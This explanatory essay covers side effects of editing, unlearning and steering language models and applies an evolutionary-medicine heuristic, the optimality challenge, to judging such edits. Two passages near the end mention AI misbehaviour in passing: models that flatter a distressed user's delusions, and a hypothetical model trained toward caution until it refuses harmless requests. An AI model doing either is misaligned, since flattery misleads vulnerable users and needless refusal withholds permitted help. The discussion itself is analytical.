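# When targeted edits to trained neural networks cause unexpected side effects

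## Trained networks and three ways to change them

Researchers can change a trained neural network by rewriting a fact, removing a body of knowledge or shifting the network's internal activity while it runs. Sometimes the change damages the network's other abilities. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) altered a single fact in GPT-J, an open language model with six billion adjustable numbers, to make it state that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. The edited model could no longer write coherent text and did little better than random guessing on three standard tests.

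Few edits end this badly. The collapse came from an editing method called ROME, and *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) soon tried to resolve the problem. Milder problems are common enough that it helps to define two terms. A side effect is any change in a model's behavior or abilities that the editors did not intend. Collateral damage is a side effect that makes the model worse at something it should still do.

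### What a trained network consists of

A neural network passes its input, converted to numbers, through a series of layers. Each layer contains simple units called neurons, which compute a weighted sum of the numbers they receive, apply a fixed nonlinear function and pass on the result. The multipliers in these sums are called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The neurons' outputs are called activations, and they vary with the input. A change to the weights therefore persists, but a change to the activations must be repeated for each input.

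Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. For each token in the text it carries a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, from the first layer to the last. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer has two blocks: an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network), which processes each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the stream. Each takes it as input, computes a new vector of the same length and adds that to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the effect of one layer on a stream x as

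x → x + attention(x) + MLP(x + attention(x))

The stream at any layer is a running sum of all the earlier blocks' outputs. Steering adds one more vector to that sum. Because the blocks' outputs are added together, a change in an early layer becomes part of the input to every later layer.

An MLP block consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The first matrix turns the stream vector into a longer list of numbers, one for each neuron, and the second turns the neurons' activations back into a vector for the stream. Researchers often treat the pair as a memory with keys and values, in which the first matrix detects a pattern, such as the end of the name "Space Needle", and the second supplies associated information, such as a location in Seattle.

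Training starts from random weights and a measure of error, the training loss. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. Backpropagation calculates, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats over a vast amount of text. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, more selective set of texts. No step assigns a fact to a particular weight. The loss depends only on the predictions, so any arrangement of weights that predicts well gives a low loss, including one in which many facts depend on the same weights.

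### Editing, unlearning and steering

Model editing starts from a trained model and one fact, which researchers write as a triple of subject, relation and object. In an example from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023), the triple is (Lionel Messi, plays for, Paris Saint-Germain), and the edit changes the object to Inter Miami. An algorithm changes a few weights directly, and the edited model should then name the new club however the user words the question. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, which alters one weight matrix in one MLP block near the middle of the network, using a formula that forces the new answer while disturbing the block's other associations as little as possible. Some methods called knowledge editing keep new facts in an external store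 and leave the weights alone. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses such a system as the baseline for methods that change weights.

Unlearning starts with a trained model and a forget set, the data whose content the model should lose. Usually there is also a retain set, data on which performance should stay the same. A common procedure uses gradient ascent to raise the loss on the forget set and ordinary gradient descent to keep it low on the retain set. This may change weights in many parts of the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) states the common intuition that the two aims conflict if the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep share a lot of structure in the network.

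In an everyday case, a customer asks a company to delete personal records that it has already used to train a model. Other requests are much vaguer. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out in *Position* that "Forget Stephen King" could refer to the author's biography, the novels, quotations from the novels or discussion of the film adaptations. Until someone decides which, nobody can say whether the loss of a film's plot from the model is a side effect or the intended result.

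Steering changes a trained model's behavior without changing its weights. It uses a vector that represents some behavior, which researchers commonly compute by running the model on prompts that express the behavior and on prompts that suppress it, then taking the difference between the average activations. While the model generates text, a program adds a multiple of this vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer. A company might, for instance, steer its chatbot toward shorter answers. Once the program stops adding the vector, the original behavior returns. The steering strength is the size of the added vector relative to the model's normal activations. Too high a strength garbles the text, so Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, look for the widest range of strengths at which the text stays intact before measuring anything else.

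### Four kinds of side effect and their measures

An edit can spill over onto closely related knowledge. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, to treat medicine as Pierre Curie's field. With some of the rival methods they tried, the model then also placed Robert Millikan, a different physicist, in medicine or biology. Researchers measure this spillover by specificity, also called locality, which is the share of nearby but unrelated questions that an edited model still answers as before. The score depends heavily on which questions are used. Meng and colleagues choose subjects that share the old answer, which for the Messi edit would mean other players at Paris Saint-Germain, and count a success when the model still gives the old answer a higher probability than the new one. Other tests draw unrelated facts at random from a large pool. Those tests are easier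 to pass because spillover is most likely on facts close to the edit, which a random draw seldom includes.

The opposite failure is an edit that stays too local. If Messi now plays for Inter Miami, he also plays in a different league and lives in a different country. A model that gives the new club and the old league has lost nothing, but it now unintentionally contradicts itself. Cohen and colleagues call the further changes that an edit logically requires its ripple effects, and they test for them up to two steps away from the edited fact. Some of their questions apply a rule, for example that if Jack Depp is a son of Johnny Depp, he is also a sibling of Lily-Rose Depp. Others combine the new fact with a second one, or refer to the subject by another name. They also test for spillover by checking that the subject's other facts are unchanged. Ren and colleagues use "portability" to mean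 the share of follow-on questions that the edited model answers correctly. These terms are not used consistently, however. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) uses "ripple effects" for unintended changes to other facts, which is nearly the reverse of what Cohen and colleagues mean.

In the Twitter case, the model lost general abilities, even the ability to form sentences. The quickest way to detect such damage is to measure perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A damaged model gives lower probabilities to ordinary prose, so its perplexity rises. Yang and colleagues needed only 50 sentences to screen thousands of edited models for the few that had collapsed. They recommend perplexity for detecting drastic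 damage but advise against it for precise comparisons between models.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, take far more computing but show which abilities have suffered. Their scores have to be compared with the rate expected from guessing. On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, a model that has lost all ability still gets about half the answers right. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that the same unlearned model can appear to have forgotten more or less depending on whether it writes out an answer or chooses among options. A more sensitive measure is the shift in the whole set of next-token probabilities on random text, because probabilities can change well before any answer does. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this measure as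 one of several checks.

None of these numbers can replace the others. Yang and colleagues describe an edit to GPT-2 XL that reassigned a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. It got a perfect locality score even though the model had collapsed. Another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto, scored zero on locality but left the model's general abilities intact.

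Finally, an intervention can change a behavior that seems unrelated to its target. For example, steering a model toward concise answers can make it appear less expert. Researchers can't check how expert a response sounds against an answer key, so they have a second language model judge the text. Ong and colleagues use a judge that scores every response from 1 to 4 on each of 67 behaviors, and a judge from a different model family rescores some of the responses. They raise the steering strength in steps and record how fast each score rises or falls.

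Even a list of 67 behaviors can miss side effects that nobody thought to test for. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) instead compare free-form answers from the original and changed models to the same prompts. A language model proposes a one-sentence description of how the two sets of answers differ. Another language model then receives fresh answers, without labels showing which model wrote them, and has to tell them apart using that description. The results include only differences that pass this test after a statistical correction for the number of proposed differences. These checks are sensible because the language model used as a judge has biases of its own, and Pope and colleagues treat it as a noisy measuring instrument.

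### The original model or a retrained one

Whether something counts as a side effect also depends on which model the changed model is compared with. For editing and steering, this is usually the model before the change. For unlearning, it can also be a model trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that produce something close to this retrained model, and would use other names for training a model to refuse or suppressing its answers. Most of the field calls all of these unlearning.

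The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the forget set is one newspaper's report of an election that dozens of other papers covered. A model retrained without that report will still name the winner, because it can learn the result from the other papers. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that removing an example takes away only the extra knowledge that came from training on it. An unlearned model that names the winner seems to have forgotten nothing when compared with the original model, but it is behaving correctly when compared with the retrained one. By the second comparison, a model that refuses the question has changed too much.

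Collateral damage has the same ambiguity. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission and must now remove the solutions' influence. If the model then gets worse at mathematics in general, its ability has fallen seriously compared with the original. But proper removal should produce that loss if a model that never saw the solutions would be just as weak.

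Which retrained model is the right reference depends on what is being removed. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish untraining, which removes the influence of the particular examples in the forget set, from unlearning in a stricter sense, which removes the whole behavior or concept that the examples represent. A model retrained without the listed examples is the right reference for a deletion request. If the goal is to remove a dangerous skill, the reference must be a model that never saw any instance of that skill, and in practice nobody may be able to list every instance.

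Comparing an unlearned model with only the original model or only a retrained one can lead to mistakes. One common test of forgetting checks whether a model's loss on the deleted records still differs from its loss on records it never saw. A badly damaged model can pass because it predicts both poorly. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, therefore add conditions based on both references. The loss on the deleted records must move at least half as far as retraining would move it, and the loss on the retained data may move by no more than a fifth of that distance. Perplexity may rise by at most 10 percent over the original model's. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) also recommends both comparisons, with the original as a do-nothing baseline. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues for also comparing internal representations with those of a retrained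 model, because a model can stop giving an answer while recoverable traces remain inside it.

Researchers often don't retrain a large model from scratch for comparison because doing so is expensive. Gulati and Wunder, for example, work with small models and delete only data that they had added by fine-tuning. Among the benchmarks for unlearning, TOFU has a retrained reference and MUSE uses one for some of its scores. RWKU, which covers real-world knowledge, has none, and neither does WMDP, a set of questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It is hard to see how WMDP could have one, since no defined set of training texts corresponds to the knowledge it covers. A fall in a WMDP score is measured from the original model's level, so it doesn't show how a model trained without the hazardous material would have done.

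## When interventions on evolved bodies succeed

Doctors altered complex systems that nobody designed long before anyone trained a neural network, and their treatments often backfired. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) developed a heuristic for judging in advance whether a change to a healthy human body is likely to succeed. They drew on evolutionary medicine, the study of why natural selection has left bodies vulnerable to disease. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) revised the heuristic in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*.

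The heuristic concerns enhancement, which improves some part of the body beyond its normal healthy range or adds a new capacity. Repair looks easier because the doctor only has to find what has broken in a design that used to work, while enhancement requires improving a working design that no engineer could have produced.

Suppose a pill improves memory by raising the level of a substance that the brain already makes. Mutations could have raised that level too, and if more of the substance were purely beneficial, natural selection should have spread those mutations long ago. Anyone who proposes the pill therefore has to answer the optimality challenge by explaining why humans have not already evolved to make more of the substance. Bostrom and colleagues compare the challenge to G. K. Chesterton's advice not to clear away a fence across a road until you know why it is there.

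They also compare evolution to a surpassingly great engineer, and find the comparison useful mainly where it fails. People with much less skill might still improve the engineer's work if the body now lives under different conditions (altered trade-offs), if the engineer lacked a necessary tool or enough time (evolutionary incapacity), or if the engineer had a goal other than what people want (value discordance).

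### Altered trade-offs

Every adaptation is a compromise. Nesse and Williams (1998), in *Evolution and the Origins of Disease*, point out that arm bones three times as thick would almost never break, but people would move heavily and clumsily and constantly need calcium. Natural selection reached most of its compromises while humans lived as hunter-gatherers. Where conditions have changed since then, the best compromise may have changed too. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish changes in people's resources from changes in the demands they face.

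Food is the clearest new resource. The brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, and in newborns it accounts for 60 percent of metabolism. A bigger or busier brain would have put our ancestors at greater risk of starving, and a bigger head would have made birth more dangerous. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have relaxed both limits. A treatment that slightly prolonged brain growth in infancy would therefore meet the optimality challenge well, because its main drawback is much smaller now than it was for our ancestors.

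The same argument does not work for caffeine or modafinil, drugs that keep people awake. People with enough food could safely sleep less if sleep only saved energy, but it has other functions, which biologists understand poorly, so nobody can say whether the trade-off has changed.

Human appetite evolved under demands that have since changed. When food was scarce and unreliable, people who craved fat and sugar and stored the surplus were more likely to survive a famine. In rich countries, obesity and diabetes are now the greater danger, so there is no general evolutionary reason to keep the appetite we inherited. But Bostrom and Sandberg note that weight loss also carries risks, and suggest that an aversion to unhealthy food might be safer than a general loss of appetite.

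### Evolutionary incapacity

Evolution cannot produce some traits. Cells build things from proteins, in water, using weak chemical forces, so no animal has diamond tooth enamel, however useful it might be. Bostrom and colleagues call this fundamental inability, and they require that evolution was unable to produce the result by any means, not just by the means the intervention uses. If no cell could make a certain synthetic drug but one of the body's own hormones could have had the same effect, we would still have to explain why evolution didn't produce that effect.

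Evolution can also get stuck at a local optimum, a state that any small change makes worse even though some larger change would make it better. The human appendix may be an example. It has a limited role in immunity, and before surgery and antibiotics an infected appendix was often fatal. Nesse and Williams explain why it may have persisted despite natural selection. Inflammation makes the appendix swell, and the swelling squeezes the artery that supplies it. With less blood, the tissue is less able to resist bacteria, and the infection causes more swelling. A slender appendix is especially prone to this cycle, so each step toward a smaller one may have raised the risk of death, although having none would have been safer. A surgeon can remove the whole appendix at once, which avoids the more dangerous intermediate sizes.

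Inheritance creates another such trap. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause a dangerous anemia. Where malaria is common, it would be best for everyone to have exactly one copy. Genetic screening could achieve this, but natural selection cannot, because when both parents have one copy, each child has a one-in-four chance of inheriting two and a one-in-four chance of inheriting none. Selection can also stall when one gene affects several traits (pleiotropy), improving some and harming others.

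Finally, evolution may not have had enough time. If a gene gives its carriers a small proportional advantage *s* in each generation, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of roughly 1 + *s* each time. Growing from one in 10,000 to half the population then takes about

ln(9,999) / *s* ≈ 9.2 / *s* generations.

Bostrom and Sandberg put this time at 9,200 generations for an advantage of 0.1 percent, or 230,000 years at 25 years per generation. For an advantage of 10 percent, they put it at 92 generations, or 2,300 years.

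Their example of such a lag is the ability to digest milk as an adult. Most mammals stop producing lactase, the enzyme that breaks down milk sugar, after infancy. Dairy farming made continued production useful, and selection has favored it for 5,000 to 10,000 years. By the formula above, even a gene with an advantage of 2 to 5 percent would have needed that long to reach half of a single well-mixed population. Only about 35 percent of the world's adults have the trait. A lactase pill easily meets the challenge because it gives the enzyme to people who lack a trait that evolution has not yet had time to spread. The example fits equally well under altered trade-offs, since dairy farming is a recent change in conditions. Bostrom and colleagues intend their categories as a rough guide, and an intervention needs only one good answer to the challenge, whichever category that answer belongs to.

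### Value discordance and its price

Natural selection favors traits that leave more surviving offspring, but people also want other things. Contraception is the clearest example. A voluntary way to switch off fertility would usually have left people with fewer descendants, so humans did not evolve one. People who want to plan their families can value contraception for that same effect.

A trait people want may also benefit others at the expense of the person who has it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. The body could probably have evolved to make a similar substance, so greater compassion must have disadvantaged the individual in some way. Perhaps compassionate people spared enemies who later came back, or gave more help than they received. A society might welcome those effects.

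In both cases we can say how the change would have reduced reproductive success and decide that the reduction is acceptable or even desirable. It isn't enough to know that natural selection favors different traits than we do. If natural selection could have produced a trait and didn't, the trait probably reduced fitness somehow, and unless we can identify how, the reason might turn out to be a serious illness.

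Joe Tsien of Princeton and colleagues created a strain of mice called Doogie by altering one gene so that the animals made extra NR2B, a component of the receptors that help neurons strengthen their connections during learning. According to Scientific American's *Making Smart Mice*, these mice learned faster than ordinary mice and remembered objects for longer.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression*, then tested how such mice respond to pain. The altered mice did not differ from normal mice in tests of acute pain, but they reacted more strongly to injections of either of two substances that cause inflammation. The extra NR2B was present in areas involved in memory and in two areas of the forebrain involved in pain. *Analgesics for Algernon*, a 2001 news report, quotes the team's warning that a genetic change made to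 improve cognition may bring unintended traits. It also reports that Tsien was not convinced the mice felt more pain.

Bostrom and colleagues cite the mice as an example of a hidden drawback and think that greater sensitivity to pain would probably have been a disadvantage in the wild. That is plausible, but the experiments measured pain responses in a laboratory, not survival. *Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain* offers some support. In normal animals, NR2B increases in one of the pain areas after persistent inflammation, and the review suggests that NR2B's role in chronic pain may help explain why the brain does not make more of it during learning. This explanation would answer the optimality challenge, but it came only after the experiment had revealed the drawback.

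It is less clear that better memory itself requires more pain. *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* describes other mice, with extra activity of a different gene, that also did better at recognizing objects. Their reported drawback was slower unlearning of a fear. The drawback may depend as much on how one improves memory as on the improvement itself.

### Why people can often block a fever or a cough

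Many common medicines seem to fail the optimality challenge because they suppress useful defenses. Fever is a regulated rise in the body's target temperature that helps destroy pathogens. Infected lizards were more likely to die when experimenters kept them from moving to a warmer part of the cage. Coughing clears the lungs, and people who cannot cough are likely to die of pneumonia. Yet people often suppress fevers and coughs, usually without obvious harm. *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders* treats the apparent safety of painkillers as a similar puzzle, since it is unclear why natural selection would produce so much pain that people can do without.

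Nesse and Williams call their answer the smoke-detector principle. A smoke alarm sensitive enough to detect every fire will also go off when someone burns toast. The body likewise cannot detect danger with certainty. Unnecessary vomiting wastes a few calories, but failing to vomit up a poison may be fatal. A defense that usually responds to false alarms can therefore be the best one available.

Nesse (2004) put this as a rule in *What's Your Law?*: an optimal system triggers an all-or-nothing defense whenever the defense costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. For a single danger with probability *p*, the condition is

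cost of the defense < *p* × (harm without the defense − harm with it).

Suppose vomiting up a poison prevents 100 times as much harm as the vomiting itself causes. The body should then vomit whenever the chance of poison is above 1 percent. Near that threshold, about 99 of every 100 episodes are unnecessary, so a drug that blocked any one episode would almost certainly do no harm.

Blocking the response isn't necessarily safe on average, because in the hundredth case the damage is 100 times as great, which cancels out everything saved in the other 99. Where poison is more likely than 1 percent, blocking does more harm than good overall. Nesse and Williams report a study of diarrhea caused by the bacterium *Shigella* in which people who took antidiarrheal drugs stayed sick longer and were more likely to have complications than people who took a placebo. In parts of Africa, iron supplements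 led to more infectious disease, because the body lowers the iron in its blood during an infection to keep it from bacteria. A trial of a fever drug in people with mild colds could easily miss this kind of harm, since few of them would have needed the fever.

Blocking a defense is more likely to succeed when the person doing it has information the body lacks. In *The Smoke Detector Principle*, Nesse (2018) notes that better information allows fewer false alarms with no loss of safety. A doctor who has ruled out poisoning has such information. Bostrom and Sandberg count it among the new resources that can alter a trade-off, and give the example of a transplant patient. The immune system attacks the donated organ as if it were an infection, and doctors, who know it isn't, suppress the attack with drugs. People may also have reason to block a defense simply because avoiding pain and nausea matters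 more to them than it did for evolutionary fitness. This is a case of value discordance, and they accept an occasional missed alarm in exchange for relief.

### From an answer to a decision

People may find no plausible answer to the optimality challenge for a proposed intervention, as with drugs that reduce the need for sleep. Bostrom and colleagues then advise great caution and special attention to subtle side effects, but they don't advise giving up in every such case. A long record of successful use or experiments on a closely similar system, such as an animal model, can be reassuring even when nobody knows why the body is as it is.

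Having a plausible argument against an intervention is different from not knowing whether it would work. More sensitive hearing might sometimes be useful, but Nesse and Williams observe that the sound of air molecules striking our eardrums would distract us. That is still true in modern life, and the noise would defeat any obvious human purpose for such hearing. When none of the three answers applies, we have strong reason to expect the intervention to fail or backfire.

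Sometimes plausible accounts of a trait's origin conflict. Nausea in early pregnancy coincides with the period when toxins could most harm the fetus, and the researcher Margie Profet proposed that it evolved as protection against them. Women with more nausea were less likely to miscarry, though Nesse and Williams call this evidence hardly conclusive. If the nausea is a useless by-product of pregnancy, suppressing it would remove no protection. Bostrom and colleagues recommend considering what each account implies for the intervention. If all the accounts favor it, it doesn't matter which is true. Otherwise one can weigh their probabilities, look for more evidence or leave the body alone.

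The case for an intervention is strongest when there is a convincing explanation of why humans would not have evolved the trait even if it were beneficial. The lactase pill is an example. Bostrom and Sandberg call this a green light, but it removes only the suspicion that evolution avoided the change for a good reason. The intervention may still fail or have incidental side effects.

In the earlier chapter, Bostrom and Sandberg describe an enhancement as a pair: an intervention, such as taking a drug, and the trait it is meant to produce. The optimality challenge is mainly about the trait, but a drug may also affect the body in ways unrelated to why the trait never evolved. For instance, fast blood clotting was valuable when wounds were common, and now that they are rarer, some people may benefit from reducing it with low-dose aspirin. The altered trade-off explains why slower clotting might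 help, and one would expect it to cause more bleeding. But one couldn't predict from the trade-off that aspirin can also irritate the stomach. Only knowledge of the drug or a clinical trial would reveal that, and the heuristic is meant to supplement trials, not replace them.

### Does the heuristic assume too much optimality?

Powell and Buchanan (2011), in *Breaking Evolution's Chains*, object that the heuristic relies on "strong adaptationism", the view that natural selection has shaped nearly every trait close to the best possible form. They reject the comparison of evolution to a master engineer because evolution works under constraints that deliberate genetic modification could remove. If many traits are accidents or leftovers, evolution's failure to make an improvement often doesn't indicate a hidden drawback, and caution based on that failure would stop useful work.

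Bostrom and colleagues reply that they use their heuristic to look for ways in which evolution is not optimal. They also argue that overestimating evolution leads to only one kind of error, which is being suspicious of some harmless interventions. An intervention that passes such a strict test therefore deserves more confidence.

This is a good reply to the charge of adaptationism, but a harmful change can still look safe for other reasons, such as a mistake about the past. Stories about life on the savanna are easy to invent and hard to check, and a false one can be plausible.

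Powell and Buchanan have another objection, which is harder to answer. The heuristic relies on what a trait evolved to do, which they argue is indirect and sometimes misleading evidence about what will happen if someone changes it. Suppose that selection favored a gene for its effect on the liver, and that the developing heart later came to depend on it too. The effect on the liver would fully explain why the gene spread, but removing the gene would damage both organs. Powell and Buchanan would instead judge an intervention by cause and effect in the individual organism's development.

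The two sides partly agree. Powell and Buchanan grant in their companion chapter that appeals to the wisdom of nature contain a "kernel of truth" and that genetic modification needs cautionary rules. Bostrom and colleagues agree that a complete understanding of the body's mechanisms would make their heuristic unnecessary. They differ over how much we can learn from evolutionary history until we have that understanding. The examples in the two chapters on the heuristic cannot settle this, because the authors chose them to explain how it works and did not count how often it separates interventions that succeed from those that fail.

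## Applying the same test to a trained network

The optimality challenge applies to a trained network with only a change of wording: if this change would improve the model, why did training not already make it? In this analogy, training corresponds to natural selection, low training loss to reproductive success, and the training text to the environment in which humans evolved. The analogy is a way to organize the evidence about edits, not an established theory of networks.

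A little calculus shows why the question is a fair one. Suppose gradient descent has brought the weights *w* to a minimum of the training loss *L*. If an editor adds a small change δ to the weights, the new loss is approximately

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + ½ δᵀHδ

where the matrix *H* describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The slope at a minimum is zero, so only the curvature term remains, and it cannot be negative. A small edit can therefore raise the average loss or leave it about the same, but it cannot lower it. The edit may still be worthwhile if people care about something other than the average loss on the training text, or if small steps in the weights could not reach the improvement.

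The three answers from medicine fit these gaps. Trade-offs have changed if the model now does different work from what its training text prepared it for. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that better mathematical ability might be worth having today even if it left less of the brain for processing smells. Similarly, a company that uses a model only to write code might accept worse poetry in exchange for better code. Optimizer incapacity, the counterpart of evolutionary incapacity, means that training had no way to make the change or not enough time. Value discordance arises because the loss measures only how well a model predicts text, including text that its developers never want it to produce.

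### Five proposed edits

GPT-J came out in 2021, so its training text could not have covered Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022. Adding this fact to the model is like taking a lactase pill. The change could not have happened during training, and there is no reason to think it would have been harmful, since a model trained on later text learns the same fact through ordinary training. The test predicts that the model can hold the new fact with little harm. The main thing it could lose is the old answer, which is still correct for questions about 2020.

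None of the three answers applies to an edit that moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Rome. The true location helps a model predict text about Seattle's skyline, its 1962 World's Fair and the way to the nearest monorail station. Conditions have not changed, training could have stored "Rome" just as easily if the texts had supported it, and most users want the true answer. We should therefore expect the edit to make the model worse. Even if a researcher wants the false answer for an experiment, the model still either gets more facts wrong or contradicts itself. Some published test edits are of this kind, such as those that change Pierre Curie's field to medicine and move Vanderbilt University to Toronto, so their side effects may be worse than those of an ordinary update.

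Models retain hazardous and memorized text because doing so lowers the loss, which counts correctly predicting a stranger's phone number as much as predicting anything else. Developers have other aims, so removing such text passes the test as a case of value discordance, provided they can identify what the model will do worse. Removing the phone number makes the model worse at predicting the few documents that contain it, which nobody needs it to do. Removing hazardous biology has a greater downside, because the same knowledge of how a virus enters cells is useful to people who make vaccines.

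For a broad trait such as frankness, the prediction depends on whether training worked against the trait. Web text contains both blunt and evasive writing, and a model trained only to predict it learns to imitate both. Making that model franker would make it somewhat worse at imitating evasive writers, a loss few people would mind. But later training may discourage frankness. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a forum post, describes models that go along with a distressed user's delusions, and attributes this to training them to make conversations enjoyable for users. In that case, the known drawback of greater frankness is that some users will like the answers less, which developers may gladly accept. This resembles Bostrom and colleagues' compassion drug.

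An edit is less likely to help if developers have already trained for the trait it targets. Suppose they rewarded caution and stopped when the model began to refuse harmless requests. They could easily have made the model more cautious, so an edit that does so will probably backfire unless the model's users or tasks have changed.

The last proposal is to attach an outside source of facts, such as a database that the model searches before it answers. The proposal passes the test on grounds of optimizer incapacity, because gradient descent only adjusts existing weights and could not have added the database. This argument is convincing for this morning's share prices or a firm's private files. It doesn't cover facts that training could have put in the weights, such as the capital of France, so looking those up may add nothing. Bostrom and colleagues expect some devices unlike anything in nature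 to fit poorly with the body. Similarly, a retrieved document may contradict what the model's weights contain.

### The aim of an edit and the means

These five predictions concern the aim of an edit, which is the change someone wants in what the model knows or does. The means, which are the particular changes to weights or activations, can do damage even when the aim is sensible. The aim of the Twitter edit easily passes the test, because a model can know about the purchase and still write sentences. GPT-J collapsed because of the way ROME changed weights that the model also needed for other things.

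A better editing method cannot fix a bad goal either. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Rome would be wrong about something even if the method were flawless.

In principle, retraining could separate the losses caused by an edit's aim from those caused by the editing method. Researchers would train a new model on text altered only as the aim requires. Apart from chance differences between training runs, whatever the new model does worse than the original results from the aim, and any further loss in the edited model comes from the method. Most experiments skip this step and measure both losses together.

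It is easier to keep the training goal fixed and vary the method. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) did this with ordinary fine-tuning. They trained a language model with four billion weights on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and yes-or-no reading questions, one after another. One version used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that follows gradients, and the other used evolution strategies, which need no gradients. At each step of evolution strategies, a program makes 30 copies of the model, adds random changes to every weight in each copy and scores the copies on the task. It then averages the random changes, counting those from higher-scoring copies more heavily, and adds a multiple of this average to the model's weights.

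When each task was trained separately, evolution strategies and GRPO reached similar accuracy. On the arithmetic puzzles, for example, evolution strategies reached 75.1 percent and GRPO 74.5 percent. But after training on all four tasks in sequence, evolution strategies had moved the weights 94 times as far as GRPO. Both methods had side effects, but on different abilities. Evolution strategies lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.5 to 73.8 percent, while GRPO raised it to 78.3. On a test of following instructions, the score rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 points with GRPO.

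Hoy and colleagues explain the extra distance as a random walk. Most directions in a space of four billion weights hardly affect the score on a task, so selection does not correct the random changes in those directions, and they accumulate. The expected distance is roughly

α √(dT / N)

for a learning rate α, *d* weights, *T* steps and *N* copies. With their settings, this gives 0.00075 × √(4,000,000,000 × 400 / 30) ≈ 173, and the distance they measured after four tasks was 173.0. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also links forgetting under this method to changes that are larger and spread over more weights than GRPO's.

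### Does training resemble natural selection?

Natural selection works on random mutations, whereas backpropagation calculates which way to move every weight. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman considers this mainly a difference in efficiency. Under certain assumptions, the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness, and backpropagation computes the same kind of update much faster.

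Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a simple version of this claim. Their procedure adds a small random number to every weight of a single network. It always accepts the mutation if the loss *U* falls, and if the loss rises by Δ*U* it accepts with probability exp(−βΔ*U*), where a larger β means stricter selection. Harmful mutations fail more often than helpful ones, so the accepted steps tend to go downhill. For very small mutations of typical size σ, the average path of the weights *x* over many runs is

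dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∇U

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. The proof does not cover populations of networks that exchange parts, and Whitelam and colleagues note that more complicated evolutionary methods do not reduce to simple gradient descent. The average also hides the randomness in each run. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, accumulated randomness accounted for most of the distance that the weights moved.

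In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic start from a population genetics model. Their algorithms try many random changes and take the best one. As the number of tries grows and the steps shrink, the chosen change approaches a step of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small batch of data. They also argue that when a model already performs well, the vast majority of nearby changes are harmful or neutral. This is close to the assumption behind the optimality challenge, but their argument requires the new task to be small compared with what the model has already learned.

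*Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) works in the opposite direction, deriving stochastic gradient descent and several related methods from the evolution of an asexual population. The derivation requires random noise of a specific form to represent genetic drift. Adam, a widely used optimizer, fits only after a change to its momentum term, which carries earlier steps into later ones. Grimmer criticizes Whitelam and colleagues for borrowing an "evolutionary temperature" from physics. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) puts natural selection and many learning algorithms into one formula, but Grimmer objects that the formula only classifies algorithms and cannot identify which of them faithfully simulate evolution.

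The formal results make the comparison less arbitrary, but they describe how an optimizer moves. They don't show that editing a network causes the same side effects as altering a body. Backpropagation's greater efficiency does strengthen the challenge in one respect, because gradient descent is less likely than natural selection to have missed a small improvement that was available throughout training.

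### Quintin Pope's objections

The AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects most arguments from evolution to AI training. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he responds to the prediction that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable, as humans did. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning is lost when they die, and selection only slightly changes the traits of the next generation. Humans escaped this limit by passing on knowledge through culture. Pope argues that AI training never had this limit, so he sees no reason to expect a similar leap.

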